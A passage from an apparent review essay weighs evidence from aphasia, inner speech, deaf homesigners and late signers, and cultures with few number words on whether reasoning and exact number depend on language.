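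A second analysis used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Players have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the examiner tells them only whether each choice was right. The examiner then changes the rule without warning, and players have to work out the new one. The 46 people with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the 6 categories, compared with 4.4 for the 35 people without it.

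Another possible explanation is that the strokes also damaged areas needed for reasoning. In the Picture Arrangement study, the average injury was 136 cubic centimetres in people with aphasia and 32 in the others. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for this, along with age, education and time since the stroke, and the difference in performance remained. Adjusting for lesion size also left the card-sorting result unchanged. But two injuries of the same size can damage different systems, so controlling for size does not rule out damage to neighbouring areas as the cause. Because the injuries differed so much in size, the adjusted results also depend heavily on whether the statistical model estimated the effect of size correctly.

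The results also leave some doubt about whether reasoning was the main problem. Baldo and colleagues chose another test, Picture Completion, because it requires less reasoning than Picture Arrangement. People point out what is missing from a drawing, such as a number on a keypad. The group with aphasia averaged 49.0% and the other group 68.5%. This difference was not significant after the adjustments, but it was still almost 20 points, compared with 26 for Picture Arrangement. By the test's norms, 18.9% of people with aphasia were significantly impaired on Picture Completion and only 13.5% on Picture Arrangement.

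Damage to neighbouring areas does not easily explain which patients had the most trouble. Card-sorting scores correlated with how well patients understood speech (r = .46), but not significantly with how fluently they spoke or how well they named objects. People with Broca's aphasia, who speak with great effort and typically have damage to the frontal lobe, often did fairly well. Those with Wernicke's aphasia, who speak fluently but make little sense and understand little, did very badly. If damage to the frontal part of the multiple demand network had caused the trouble, we might have expected the people with Broca's aphasia to do worse than those with Wernicke's.

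Damage further back in the brain might explain the pattern better. In *On the Status of Object Concepts in Aphasia*, Chertkow, Bub and colleagues identified five people with aphasia who had trouble with the meanings of things even on tests without words. Their injuries, unlike those of the other patients, all reached the back of the left temporal lobe. Their aphasia was also more severe, so it is unclear whether their trouble came from losing language or from losing a store of knowledge that language also uses. Baldo and colleagues, whose earlier work linked relational reasoning to nearby areas, accept that language and reasoning might depend on separate but overlapping networks.

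Both sides agree that reasoning does not depend on grammar. Baldo and colleagues also found that many people with severe grammatical problems reasoned well. They think reasoning suffers when people lose what they call core language, the ability to understand and produce meaningful language at all. On this view, patients such as Varley's could still talk to themselves in some form, since they could match single words to pictures.

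A person with severe Wernicke's aphasia who reasoned normally would be strong evidence against the core-language view. Baldo and colleagues looked for one in their data, but all seven people with the most severe comprehension problems completed at most one card-sorting category. One person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70% on Picture Arrangement, above the average for people without aphasia, although Baldo and colleagues describe this as moderately impaired. Seven people is a small group, and card sorting is not an ideal test for them because the examiner gives feedback in words. The brain scans are also a problem for the core-language view, because the language network responds to word meanings as well as grammar, yet it barely responded to the number rules or geometric patterns.

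Another possibility is that words help people attend to one feature and ignore the rest. Card sorting requires this, because a player sorting by colour has to ignore shape and number. Koemeda-Lutz and colleagues (1987), in *Organization of and access to semantic memory in aphasia*, noted that in earlier experiments people with aphasia had trouble sorting pictures by a single feature but did almost normally when they could rely on broad associations. They asked 55 people with aphasia and 29 with damage to the right side of the brain to match pictures by either a property or a category.

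The people with aphasia did worse at both, so their difficulty was not limited to single features. The gap was larger when the property was not obvious or the object was not typical of its category. When the researchers added a verbal label for the property or category, the people with aphasia improved and the others did not. The labels may have directed their attention to the right feature, or may only have made the task clearer. The comparison group had injuries on the other side of the brain, so damage to areas next to the language network could also explain the results.

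### Verbal interference and inner speech

Researchers can also interfere with language in healthy people, which avoids the problem of brain damage. Many people experience inner speech, or talking silently to themselves. If they use it to solve a problem, they should do worse while repeating something irrelevant, such as the days of the week. But doing two things at once is distracting anyway, so Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, recommend a comparison with a non-verbal task, such as tapping out a pattern.

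Kean and colleagues set a stricter standard. The verbal and non-verbal tasks should be equally difficult when done alone, since otherwise the verbal task might interfere more simply because it is harder. The verbal task should then disrupt the reasoning significantly more than the non-verbal task does. Researchers should also show that the non-verbal task can disrupt something, since a task too easy to interfere with anything would be a poor comparison.

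Such studies have had mixed results. Baldo and colleagues cite several in which speaking disrupted problem-solving more than tapping did, but also some that found little or no dependence on language. In one study of reasoning about beliefs, people did worse when they had to repeat speech, but still did better than chance. In 1999, Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson reported that repeating speech interfered with a task in which adults had to combine spatial information with a landmark. This seemed to support Carruthers's idea that people use sentences to join information from different domains. But Varley's group gave a task of this kind to five people with aphasia and concluded that language probably helps performance but is not critical for it.

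Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) describe how people get worse at alternating between adding and subtracting when they have to repeat words at the same time. The effect disappears if a symbol or colour shows which operation comes next. This suggests that inner speech may help by reminding people what to do, and that a visual cue works just as well.

We may not learn much about grammar from even a well-designed interference study. Kean and colleagues point out that repeating syllables or words mainly occupies the brain's speech areas, not the language network. Someone who loses track of a problem while repeating "Monday, Tuesday" may have been using silent speech to remember the steps, without reasoning in sentences.

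People also differ in how much inner speech they report. Nedergaard and Lupyan used a questionnaire to select 46 adults who reported little of it and 47 who reported a lot. When asked to recall five words that didn't sound alike, in order, those who reported little inner speech got an average of 3.7 right and the others 4.2. Those who reported little also judged less accurately whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. For rhymes with similar spellings, such as "bone" and "cone", they were right 84% of the time and the others 92%. These differences disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during the tasks.

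The groups did about equally well at switching between addition and subtraction, even without a cue. Categories also affected them similarly in a visual task, in which people took longer to tell two cats apart than to tell a cat from a dog. In an article from the University of Copenhagen (2024), Nedergaard suggests that people without an inner voice may have learned other strategies. Some said they tapped a different finger for each operation.

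These results are evidence that people can control their behaviour in different ways, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning. Memory for words and judgements about rhymes concern language itself, and none of the tasks resembled a syllogism or a matrix problem. With about 90 participants, the study could reliably detect only medium or large differences between the groups.

The questionnaire also measured how often people notice and rely on inner speech, not whether they are capable of it. Lind (2025) argues in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* that Nedergaard and Lupyan had no basis for concluding that some people have no inner speech at all. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe a condensed form of inner speech that has lost much of its sound and grammar, and people may not recognise it as a voice. A report of no inner voice is therefore weak evidence that someone thinks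 without language.

Inner speech may still be important to the people who rely on it. The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor remembered a "dramatic silence" in her head after a stroke on the left side of her brain, and found it harder to think problems through. But the stroke could have affected her reasoning in other ways. Baldo and colleagues also mention research in which inner speech helped European Americans with non-verbal reasoning but hindered some East Asian Americans on particular tasks. If those findings are right, reasoning in words may be partly a learned habit.

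### Could language still be at work?

Lupyan et al. object that specialised brain areas do not rule out language influencing reasoning. A long sum is easier when we can see it written down, even though our eyes do no arithmetic. In the same way, the language network might help other systems to reason without doing any reasoning itself.

Kean and colleagues largely accept this. They think words can store the intermediate results of reasoning, as digits and diagrams can, but nobody knows whether words are especially good at it. S.A. and G.S. did so well that they cannot have needed much help from language on the tests they took, but language might matter more for problems that take hours and have many steps. We also don't know how they would have scored before their injuries. The evidence that reasoning doesn't take place in language is therefore much stronger than the evidence that language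 doesn't help with it.

Chomsky's side of the debate raises a more radical objection. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, relies on Chomsky's distinction between competence, a person's underlying knowledge of language, and performance, the use of that knowledge. Some people who cannot read have normal language, so failing a reading test doesn't show that someone lacks the underlying knowledge. Watumull thinks aphasia tests have the same limitation, because a patient who cannot speak or understand sentences might still use the inner system of language to think.

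This is possible, and some people with aphasia seem to know words that they cannot produce. But S.A. and G.S. had trouble producing and understanding grammar in both speech and writing. The damage would have to cut off an intact system from all of these uses while leaving it available for reasoning. The objection also doesn't explain why the language networks of healthy people, who have normal access to language, do not respond to harder deductions. Watumull could reply that the network, too, is only involved in using language, but then it is unclear what evidence could count against the claim that people think in language.

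Part of the disagreement is about what counts as language. Watumull includes a general ability to build structures out of words, numbers or musical notes, and describes it as effectively a language of thought. Kean and colleagues are also sympathetic to a language of thought, in which reasoning resembles running small programs made of concepts. They deny only that it is English or any other natural language. If the ability Watumull describes needs no words and can survive the loss of all ordinary grammar, the two views are closer than they seem, and Watumull's would give little support to the idea that people owe their general intelligence to the languages they learn from others.

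None of this evidence shows whether people need language to become good at reasoning, and Kean and colleagues leave that question open. S.A. had used language for 45 years before his injury, and G.S. for 48. The patients in Baldo's groups had all spoken English since early childhood and had at least eight years of education. They could all have learned to reason partly through language and kept that ability after their injuries. To find out how much language contributes to learning to reason, researchers need to study people who grew up without a full language. Baldo and colleagues also tested one such person, Chelsea, a deaf woman who first had access to a full language at 32.

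## What happens to minds that grow up without a full language?

Like Chelsea, most people who reach adulthood without a full language are deaf. A deaf child whose parents sign learns to sign as easily as a hearing child learns to speak. But only 5 to 10% of deaf children have deaf parents who sign, according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017). The others have hearing parents, few of whom become fluent signers.

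What happens to these children depends largely on where they live. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* (Begby, 2023) states that with adequate support, most of them eventually become fluent in a sign language, though they start late. However, *Convergence and Emergence* (Coppola, Flaherty and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 90% of deaf people in Nicaragua have no access to a language or to education. Children can be deprived of language even in a loving family.

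If a late signer does badly on a test, the cause might be deafness or learning a language late. Psychologists can separate these by also testing native signers, deaf children who have had a language from birth because their parents sign. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal compared the two groups on false-belief tests that used few words and showed people's thoughts in pictures. The late signers did worse, even after the researchers accounted for grammar, spatial ability and executive function, which is the ability to control one's attention and impulses.

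The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes an exception, a small group of native signers who did no better than other deaf adults on advanced tests about other minds. Those tests were probably in writing, so they may partly have measured reading ability. Native signers also have parents who can explain things to them, tease them and argue with them from the start. Comparing them with other deaf people can therefore show that deafness itself doesn't cause difficulty in understanding other minds, but it can't separate the effect of having a language from the effect of having people to talk to.

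### Homesign and a new sign language

Most deaf children without a language invent gestures to communicate with their families. Over the years these can grow into a homesign system with considerable structure. Gagne and Coppola mention regular patterns in how adult homesigners form their gestures, and even a grammatical subject. But hearing relatives never fully share the system, and they use it only with the deaf person. Coppola and colleagues warn against treating homesign as something other than language. "Without a full language" is therefore best read as describing what homesigners receive from the people around them, not what they can create.

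In Nicaragua, homesigners created a new language together. A school in Managua opened in 1974 with 25 deaf students and had 251 by 1983, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. Begby recounts that the teachers tried lip-reading and finger-spelled Spanish without success, while the children developed their own signs in the schoolyard. New pupils arrived each year and learned from the older ones. Researchers call pupils who entered in the first decade the first cohort and those who entered in the second decade the second cohort. More than 1,600 people now use Nicaraguan Sign Language.

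The language changed as younger children learned it. Siegal describes an experiment in which signers watched a cartoon of a cat wobbling down a steep road after swallowing a bowling ball. First-cohort signers showed the wobble and the descent in a single hand movement, much as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture. Later cohorts mostly used a string of separate signs, some of which showed only the wobble.

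Nicaragua therefore has deaf adults who grew up with no shared language, with a very new one, or with a more developed version of it. Few other places allow this comparison. But nobody assigned people to these groups at random, and most signers learned the language at school, so they also have an education that homesigners lack.

### Tests of false belief

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, gave eight first-cohort and ten second-cohort signers a test that used hardly any words. As Scientific American describes it, participants saw pictures of two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy left, and the other moved the toy. Participants then chose the picture that finished the story, which showed the boy who had left coming back and looking either under the bed or in the new place. The first cohort, who were older, rarely used signs for mental states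 such as "know" and "think" and did badly. The second cohort used more of these signs and did better.

Two years later, Pyers and Senghas tested the signers again. First-cohort signers whose language had developed also did better on the false-belief test than before. Because the same people improved, lasting differences between the cohorts, such as in their early schooling, cannot explain the change. The result is not conclusive evidence that language was the cause, although the neuroscience publication The Transmitter describes it that way. People who were learning new signs were presumably also having new conversations, and an increased interest in other people's thoughts could have led them to learn the signs.

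Gagne and Coppola tested people with even less language. Their four homesigners were aged 26 to 35 and had at most 18 months of schooling. They compared them with six first-cohort signers, who had met other signers by age five and spent about ten years in school, and eight hearing adults, who had spoken Spanish from birth but had little or no schooling.

The homesigners did well on tests about what people can see. When the experimenter held up two pictures back to back, such as a cat and a cap, everyone knew which one the experimenter was looking at. In a harder test, participants had to choose which of four photographs showed the experimenter's view of a toy truck or a mug. The three groups did about equally well, although one homesigner and one Spanish speaker tended to pick their own view. Finally, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair, laid the print face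 down and swapped the duck for a truck. Everyone tested knew that the photograph would show the duck.

In the false-belief test, participants first formed false beliefs themselves. When choosing the best of three plates of cookies, they picked the fullest and discovered that its cookies were ceramic. They also opened a matchbox to light a candle or a cigarette and found a key inside. A newcomer then faced the same choices, and participants won a little money each time they correctly predicted what the newcomer would do.

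| Group | Passed fake cookies | Passed key in matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners who failed all predicted that the newcomer would act on the truth, by choosing the plate with the most real cookies or by matching the matchbox to a lock, so they weren't guessing. They remembered what they had found out but didn't take into account that the newcomer didn't know it.

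With only four homesigners, though, chance could explain much of the difference between the groups. Seven of the 18 participants passed the cookie test. If those seven had been picked at random, they would include no homesigners about 11% of the time. For the matchbox test, which four people passed, the figure is about 33%.

Pyers had given the same test to five of the six first-cohort signers about ten years earlier, and they had not improved since. This is hard to reconcile with the gains on the picture test. Gagne and Coppola point out that those gains did not extend to every kind of false-belief task, which suggests that learning signs for mental states is not enough to produce a general understanding of belief.

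A larger study in Peru also gave mixed results. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) tested 35 deaf people aged 6 to 22, with 0 to 16 years of language experience. All but one passed the photograph test, and the researchers excluded that person for not understanding the task. Only seven passed a false-belief test based on misleading appearances, and those who were older and had more language experience were more likely to pass. Eleven passed a test based on unexpected contents, but language experience did not predict who passed, so the results only partly support the paper's title.

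### Do these tests underestimate deaf people?

Begby thinks that psychologists drew the wrong conclusion from such results. They often describe understanding other minds as essential for communication and mature relationships, yet they also describe their deaf participants as sociable people with ordinary friendships. Homesigners make eye contact before they gesture, watch for signs that the other person has understood, and repeat or change the gesture if not. It is hard to see how they could do this with no idea of what the other person knows. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* reports that first-cohort signers also switch easily between characters' perspectives when telling a story.

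These observations show that homesigners understand a lot about other people, but false beliefs could still give them trouble. A homesigner can tell when to repeat a gesture just by noticing that the listener looks puzzled, but predicting that someone will choose a fake cookie requires working out what that person will do because of a false belief. People can probably get through most of daily life without making that kind of prediction. Begby would answer that psychologists must then stop claiming that people who fail these tests cannot communicate well or form close relationships. That is a fair point, and it suggests that any deficit is narrow.

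The Spanish speakers' results are a more serious problem, because half of them failed the cookie test and more than half failed the matchbox test, although they had spoken a full language all their lives. Begby argues that adults with jobs and families must understand false beliefs at least as well as five-year-olds do, so something must be wrong with the test. Begby also rules out missing school as the explanation, because most five-year-olds haven't been to school either. Gagne and Coppola suggest these adults spend nearly all their time with familiar people who fill in whatever they miss. They also cite research in societies without writing, where children do not always pass such tests. That might mean the ability develops differently there, or that the tests suit some cultures better than others.

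Deaf people may have a further reason to answer wrongly. They often find that hearing people know things a deaf person had no way of seeing, because someone said them aloud. Gagne and Coppola accept that this may lead deaf participants to overestimate what hearing experimenters know. A homesigner might reasonably suppose that a hearing newcomer had heard about the cookies. The homesigners' scores of zero are therefore a poor guide to how much they understand about belief. The scores are better evidence of a difference between the homesigners and the Spanish speakers, who had about as little schooling, but confirming it would take a deaf experimenter and many more participants.

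### Chelsea, Genie and the homesigners

Chelsea's results are more relevant to general intelligence than results on false belief alone, because she took a wide range of tests. She grew up with her parents and six siblings in a rural area, where her deafness went untreated until she got hearing aids as an adult. Baldo and colleagues describe a supportive home in which she did chores and looked after younger children. She communicated by pointing and miming, but there was no sign of a homesign system in her family's accounts or in videotapes of them together.

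Between the ages of 32 and 41, Chelsea scored average or better at spotting what was missing from a picture, copying patterns with coloured blocks and assembling jigsaw puzzles. She consistently did badly at arranging pictures into a story, though she seems to have understood the task, since she solved the first item. The contrast was sharpest on a matrix test, where she solved all the items that she could complete by continuing a visual pattern but only 20% of those that required relational reasoning.

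Baldo and colleagues argue that a lack of schooling would have lowered all of Chelsea's scores, not just some. Her parents did normally on a harder version of the matrix test with only six and nine years of schooling, but that is still much more than none. Gagne and Coppola avoided picture stories in their study because people learn to read them mostly at school, which could explain one of Chelsea's low scores. Her mother also had a viral illness during pregnancy of a kind associated with deafness at birth, and such infections can also affect the brain. Brain scans found nothing abnormal, but they could have missed a subtle problem.

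Language deprivation alone probably does not prevent relational reasoning, since homesigners need such reasoning to create their systems. To use a grammatical subject consistently, a homesigner has to keep track of the same role whether a dog, a boy or a truck fills it. Homesigners also lead fairly ordinary social and working lives, although they have trouble with large exact numbers. Chelsea apparently invented no such system, so she may be a poor guide to what other people can do without a full language. Alternatively, inventing a system may give homesigners some of the benefits of a language. Giving adult homesigners the same matrix test would help to decide between these possibilities.

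Genie is more famous than Chelsea, but her case is weaker evidence. She could hear, but her father kept her shut in a room for most of her childhood and punished her for making noise. The authorities in Los Angeles found her in 1970, when she was 13. She later learned many words but little grammar. Isolation, hunger and fear can all harm a child's mind, and she may also have had an intellectual disability from birth, so nobody can say how much of her difficulty came from the lack of language.

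### Space and executive function

In 2010, Pyers, Senghas, Spelke and colleagues tested spatial reasoning in the Nicaraguan cohorts. They hid an object in a room with one coloured wall, turned signers around until they were disoriented, and asked them to find it. In another test, they hid the object in a small model of the room and rotated the model while the signers could not see it. Second-cohort signers did better than first-cohort signers on both tests. Signers who described left and right consistently tended to do better in the room, while those who consistently mentioned the landmark next to an object did better with the model.

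A general advantage for the second cohort might come from better schooling, so links between particular features of a language and particular tasks are more informative. National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* goes further and suggests that human mental abilities became entwined with language as it evolved. But Varley's patients with aphasia did well enough on a similar task for her group to conclude that language was not critical. Both results make sense if people learn a way of remembering places partly through language and can still use it after losing their language.

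Gentner and colleagues reported a similar difficulty in much younger homesigners in 2013. Deaf children in Istanbul saw a card in one box, for example on the middle shelf, and had to find its match in the same position in a second box. They did worse than hearing children who had matched them on a different cognitive task. The researchers had found that homesigning children did not use gestures to describe spatial relations. The hearing children had heard people talk about "top" and "middle", but they had also had other kinds of contact with adults that the deaf children lacked.

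Some psychologists thought deafness might also impair executive function. Matthew Hall and colleagues tested this in 2017 by asking parents about their children's everyday self-control and attention. Parents of deaf native signers reported no more problems than parents of hearing children, so deafness itself does not seem to cause them. Late access to language might, but the evidence is less clear. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* (Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2020) studied 33 children fluent in American Sign Language, 12 of whom were first exposed to it between the ages of three months and seven years. Children who started later did no worse on tests of executive function or memory for locations.

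The late learners did tend to have lower non-verbal IQs than the native signers, averaging 111 compared with 116, though both groups were above the general average of 100. Twelve children are too few to rule out modest effects on the other tests, and because Richardson and colleagues chose fluent signers, they may have missed the children most affected by learning language late.

### Format, information or timing

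A lack of language could hold back someone's reasoning in at least three ways. The person might lack a format for certain thoughts, such as a sentence that puts one claim inside another ("the boy thinks that the toy is under the bed"). They might lack information that other people would have given them. Or they might miss a period of childhood in which the brain needs language to develop normally, so that learning a language later does not fully make up for the delay.

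Some evidence favours the format explanation. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes research on deaf children with delayed language, whose vocabulary and grasp of such sentences predicted their scores on false-belief tests. The tests needed very few words, so the children were not failing just because they misunderstood the questions. The spatial results also fit this explanation, since different linguistic habits were associated with success at different tasks. But the homesigners' success with the photograph shows that people do not need a sentence of this kind to keep in mind an image that no longer matches the world.

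Missing information may therefore explain more of the difficulty in understanding other people's beliefs. People can see where others look, but they mostly learn what others think by hearing or seeing them say it. Begby cites an experiment in which late signers did worse on false-belief tests than younger native signers, although the late signers were better at the language, so knowing the grammar was evidently not enough. The late signers had missed years of talk about why people do what they do, and hearing parents tend to talk about thoughts much less with deaf toddlers than with hearing ones.

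The results of the same experiment would also make sense if the late signers had missed an important period of development. Morgan and Shepard-Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, found that among 22 deaf Nicaraguans, those who started signing by age 10 did much better on a false-belief test than those who started later. They suggest that going without language beyond that age can have lasting effects. But the late learners could still describe characters' thoughts when they retold a cartoon.

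Begby argues that this study contradicts earlier ones. Only one of the 11 early learners in Nicaragua (9%) failed, whereas 65% of the deaf children aged 8 to 13 in a study by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal did. But half of the 11 were nearly 14 or older, so only about five or six could have been as young as Peterson and Siegal's children, which is too few for a meaningful comparison. Begby's other example is more troubling. People who failed the test in Morgan and Shepard-Kegl's study talked about beliefs and wishes roughly as much as those who passed, whereas Pyers and Senghas had found that using signs for beliefs and wishes predicted success.

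Pyers and Senghas's results also count against a strict cut-off, because their first-cohort signers improved as adults. But these signers had learned their first signs as children, so they had not gone entirely without a shared language. Brain scans of people who started signing somewhat late also suggest that they can catch up. Richardson and colleagues measured activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain that responds strongly to stories about what people think. As children grow up, it responds less to other social facts, such as who plays on which team. On an index where 100 would mean that the area responded no more to such facts than to stories about physical events, native-signing children averaged 55 and late-learning children 26, though there were only eight late learners in this comparison. Among adults, the researchers found no effect of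 starting late.

The evidence of a critical period is stronger for grammar. Chelsea learned many English words but still produced sentences such as "The frogs are the boy holding". People who learned American Sign Language late as a first language tend to mention only one person or animal per verb, according to *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age*. The first cohorts of signers in Nicaragua often did the same even though they had started much younger, so a lack of older signers to learn from can have a similar effect.

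It does not follow that reasoning also has a critical period. The best test would be to track people who learn their first full language as adults and see whether their reasoning improves. Chelsea is the closest case. She took the matrix test four times over nine years and never scored above the 9th percentile, although her vocabulary kept growing. Learning words did not bring her relational reasoning up to normal, but she never learned much grammar, so we can't tell from her case whether a full language would have.

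## Do people need number words to think about exact numbers?

Research on number allows better comparisons than a single case such as Chelsea's. Some people grow up with a full language that has very few number words. Nicaraguan homesigners have no full language, but they live among people who count and use money. Researchers have given both groups similar tasks, and have also tested infants and other animals.

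### Small sets and rough estimates

Humans can deal with quantity without words in two ways, both described in *Exact Equality and Successor Function* (Izard, Pica and colleagues, 2008). One is to keep track of individual objects, up to three or four at a time. An infant who sees two toys go behind a screen and a hand take one away expects to find one toy there. This works well for telling two from three, but not seven from eight. In *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, Xu and Spelke (2000) warn that many such experiments did not rule out simpler cues, such as the total amount of material on display.

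The other way is to estimate. People tell two amounts apart by their ratio, so 10 and 20 dots are as easy to tell apart as 40 and 80, while 40 and 44 are hard. Even newborns can match a display of 4 to 18 objects to a series of roughly as many sounds, according to *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers* (2009).

When adults estimate without counting, the standard deviation of their answers is often about 15% of the true number, which is 0.6 for a set of 4 objects and 3 for a set of 20. If the errors follow a bell curve and people round to the nearest whole number, they will be exactly right about 60% of the time for 4 objects and 13% of the time for 20.

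Neither system can represent exactly seven. Izard and colleagues point out that estimates lack two essential properties of whole numbers: two sets are equal only if their members pair off with none left over, and every number has a successor exactly one larger. Neither property holds for estimates that don't reliably distinguish seven from eight.

### Languages with few number words

The Pirahã are a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) tested seven of them, though most of the data came from four men. Gordon laid out batteries or nuts and asked participants to put down the same number of batteries. When they only had to match one line of batteries with another, they were right about 75% of the time for the larger sets. In a harder task, Gordon hid sweets in a box with fish drawn on the lid, then brought it out beside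 a box with one fish more or fewer. Participants rarely did better than chance at picking the right box, even when the choice was between three fish and four.

The Pirahã's errors grew in proportion to the size of the set, as college students' errors do when they estimate. Gordon took this as a rare case of language determining what people can think, because the Pirahã had words only for roughly one, roughly two and many.

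Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) found in *Number as a cognitive technology* that the Pirahã do not even have a word for "one". When the researchers added spools of thread one at a time, every speaker called the first spool *hói*. When they started with ten spools and took them away, people used *hói* for as many as six, so the word probably means something like "few". The researchers then asked 14 adults to match the spools with balloons. Nine of them also did the last task in the table.

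| Arrangement of the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line, with the balloons alongside | 54 of 56 |
| Unevenly spaced line | 50 of 56 |
| Line at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 |
| Line hidden before the participant responds | 24 of 56 |
| Spools dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

Frank and colleagues conclude that the Pirahã understood that one balloon too many would be wrong, and therefore that number words do not create the idea of an exact quantity. They see these words as a technology for remembering an exact quantity and carrying it from one place to another. They suspect that Gordon's participants made mistakes on the easiest task because the batteries rolled on an uneven surface.

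Passing the easiest task is weak evidence that someone has a concept such as "exactly nine", as Frank and colleagues recognise, because people can pass it by putting one balloon beside each spool. Another team later retested the Pirahã and found errors even on this task when there were more than three objects, so it is still unclear how well the Pirahã match sets they can see.

Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) studied 55 speakers of Mundurukú, another Amazonian language, in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*. Mundurukú has words for one to five, but speakers use the words for larger numbers loosely. They used the word for five, which can be translated as "a handful", on only 28% of trials with five dots, and also used it for six to nine.

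The Mundurukú estimated well. In one task, they watched two large groups of dots go into a can and judged whether the total was more or less than a third group. Every age group was right at least 80% of the time, and they did as well as French adults. They had much more trouble with exact subtraction, such as seeing six dots, watching four being taken away, and choosing whether none, one or two remained. Their accuracy fell quickly as the starting number rose, while the French adults' accuracy hardly changed. The answer was always small enough to name in Mundurukú, so they probably had trouble keeping track of the exact starting number.

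Chomsky suggested that the human capacity for number is an abstraction from the language faculty. The Mundurukú have a full grammar but struggle with exact arithmetic, so grammar alone does not make people good at it. Chomsky could reply that they have the capacity for number but have not developed a way to use it.

Culture is another possible explanation. The Pirahã do not use money or units of measurement, or keep track of their ages, so they may have had little practice with exact quantities. Researchers can control for this by comparing people within a single culture who differ in how high they can count.

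### Where exact matching stops

*Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) reports a study of 30 Tsimane' adults from Bolivia. Half could count only to some number between 6 and 20, and the other half could count past 40. The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words* describes how participants matched a line of pebbles with a second line, either parallel to the first or at right angles to it. The researchers added pebbles after correct answers and removed them after mistakes, to find the number at which each person stopped matching exactly.

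When the lines were parallel, the high counters made no mistakes, while the low counters were right on 70% of trials with more than five pebbles. When the lines were at right angles, the low counters began to lose track between 7 and 11 pebbles, and the high counters after 28. People switched from matching exactly to estimating at or below the highest number they could count to.

Pitt and colleagues overstate their result when they call it unambiguous evidence that language makes large exact number concepts possible. Nobody assigned people to learn more number words, so those who could count higher may also have had more schooling or done more trading. They also probably counted the pebbles. If so, the experiment shows that people keep track of large sets by counting, but not that someone who can't count to 12 has no idea what exactly 12 pebbles would be. Gibson says in Medical Xpress (2022)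 that people need some way to represent the larger numbers, but that they could use their fingers instead of words.

### Homesigners who use money

In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 20 to 29. All four had jobs and could tell which of two banknotes was worth more. The researchers compared them with four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language.

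The homesigners used their fingers to communicate about number, but not always accurately. One held up nine fingers when describing ten sheep. When shown cards with up to 20 objects and given as long as they liked, they held up the right number of fingers every time for sets of one, two or three, but only 44% of the time for larger sets. When they saw a card for a second or two, they were right on 31% of the larger sets. The unschooled hearing adults did about as badly with so little time (34%), but much better when they had time to count.

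The groups also differed when they did not have to communicate a number. In six tasks, participants matched sets of disks or series of knocks on the fist. The homesigners were 93% accurate for sets of up to three. For larger sets, they were 33% accurate, compared with 91% for the hearing adults and 94% for the signers. Neither deafness nor a lack of schooling can easily explain such a large gap, although the groups were very small.

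The homesigners did understand that sets have exact sizes. An experimenter put between 3 and 20 objects in a box, held up that many fingers, and then either changed the number of objects or just stirred them. The homesigners repeated the original gesture on 97% of trials when the number stayed the same, and never when it changed, even by one. So they knew that removing one object from a set of 20 changes the number, though they often could not work out the new one.

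This is better evidence than the Pirahã matching task that people can have the idea of an exact quantity without number words. It also makes culture a less likely explanation of the Pirahã results, because the homesigners needed exact numbers in daily life and still had trouble with them. Both groups lack a counting routine, but only the Pirahã have a full language, which suggests that counting matters more for exact numbers than the rest of language does.

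### Late language and sets of two and three

Infants, monkeys and fish can track two or three objects, so this ability should not depend on language. Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025) therefore expected late access to language to make no difference to it. In *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, they tested 153 American children aged 3 to 7. Of these, 84 had been exposed to English or American Sign Language from birth. The other 69 were deaf or hard of hearing and were first exposed later, at an average age of 2 for English and 3½ for sign.

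The children watched balls drop one at a time into a wooden elephant's head and roll out of its trunk, then said whether a ball was still stuck inside. On one trial two balls went in and two came out, and on another three went in and two came out. Children counted as successful only if they got both right. The odds of success were about 2.6 times as high for children with language from birth, after the researchers adjusted for age, family background and whether the child spoke or signed.

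The finding challenges the claim that the small-number system develops equally well whatever a child's experience of language. Animals also have this system, so it can exist without language, but Quam and colleagues suggest that human children may need early language for it to develop normally.

Memory difficulties could also explain the result. The children had to remember how many balls went in while others were coming out, and earlier research found that deaf children with late access to language did worse on a non-verbal memory task. The homesigners also found small sets harder when they had to match knocks or could no longer see the disks. Some late learners may have had trouble understanding the instructions. Two trials per child cannot separate these possibilities. The late learners' families also had lower social status on average, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct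 for this.

Children who understood what number words mean also did better, but being able to recite the words made no difference. Learning to count may improve children's attention to small sets, or children who track small sets well may find it easier to learn to count.

Estimation may also depend on early experience. According to a summary in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, deaf preschoolers learning spoken language were worse than hearing children at telling quantities apart. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how long each child had been able to hear speech.

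### How a list of words could teach exact number

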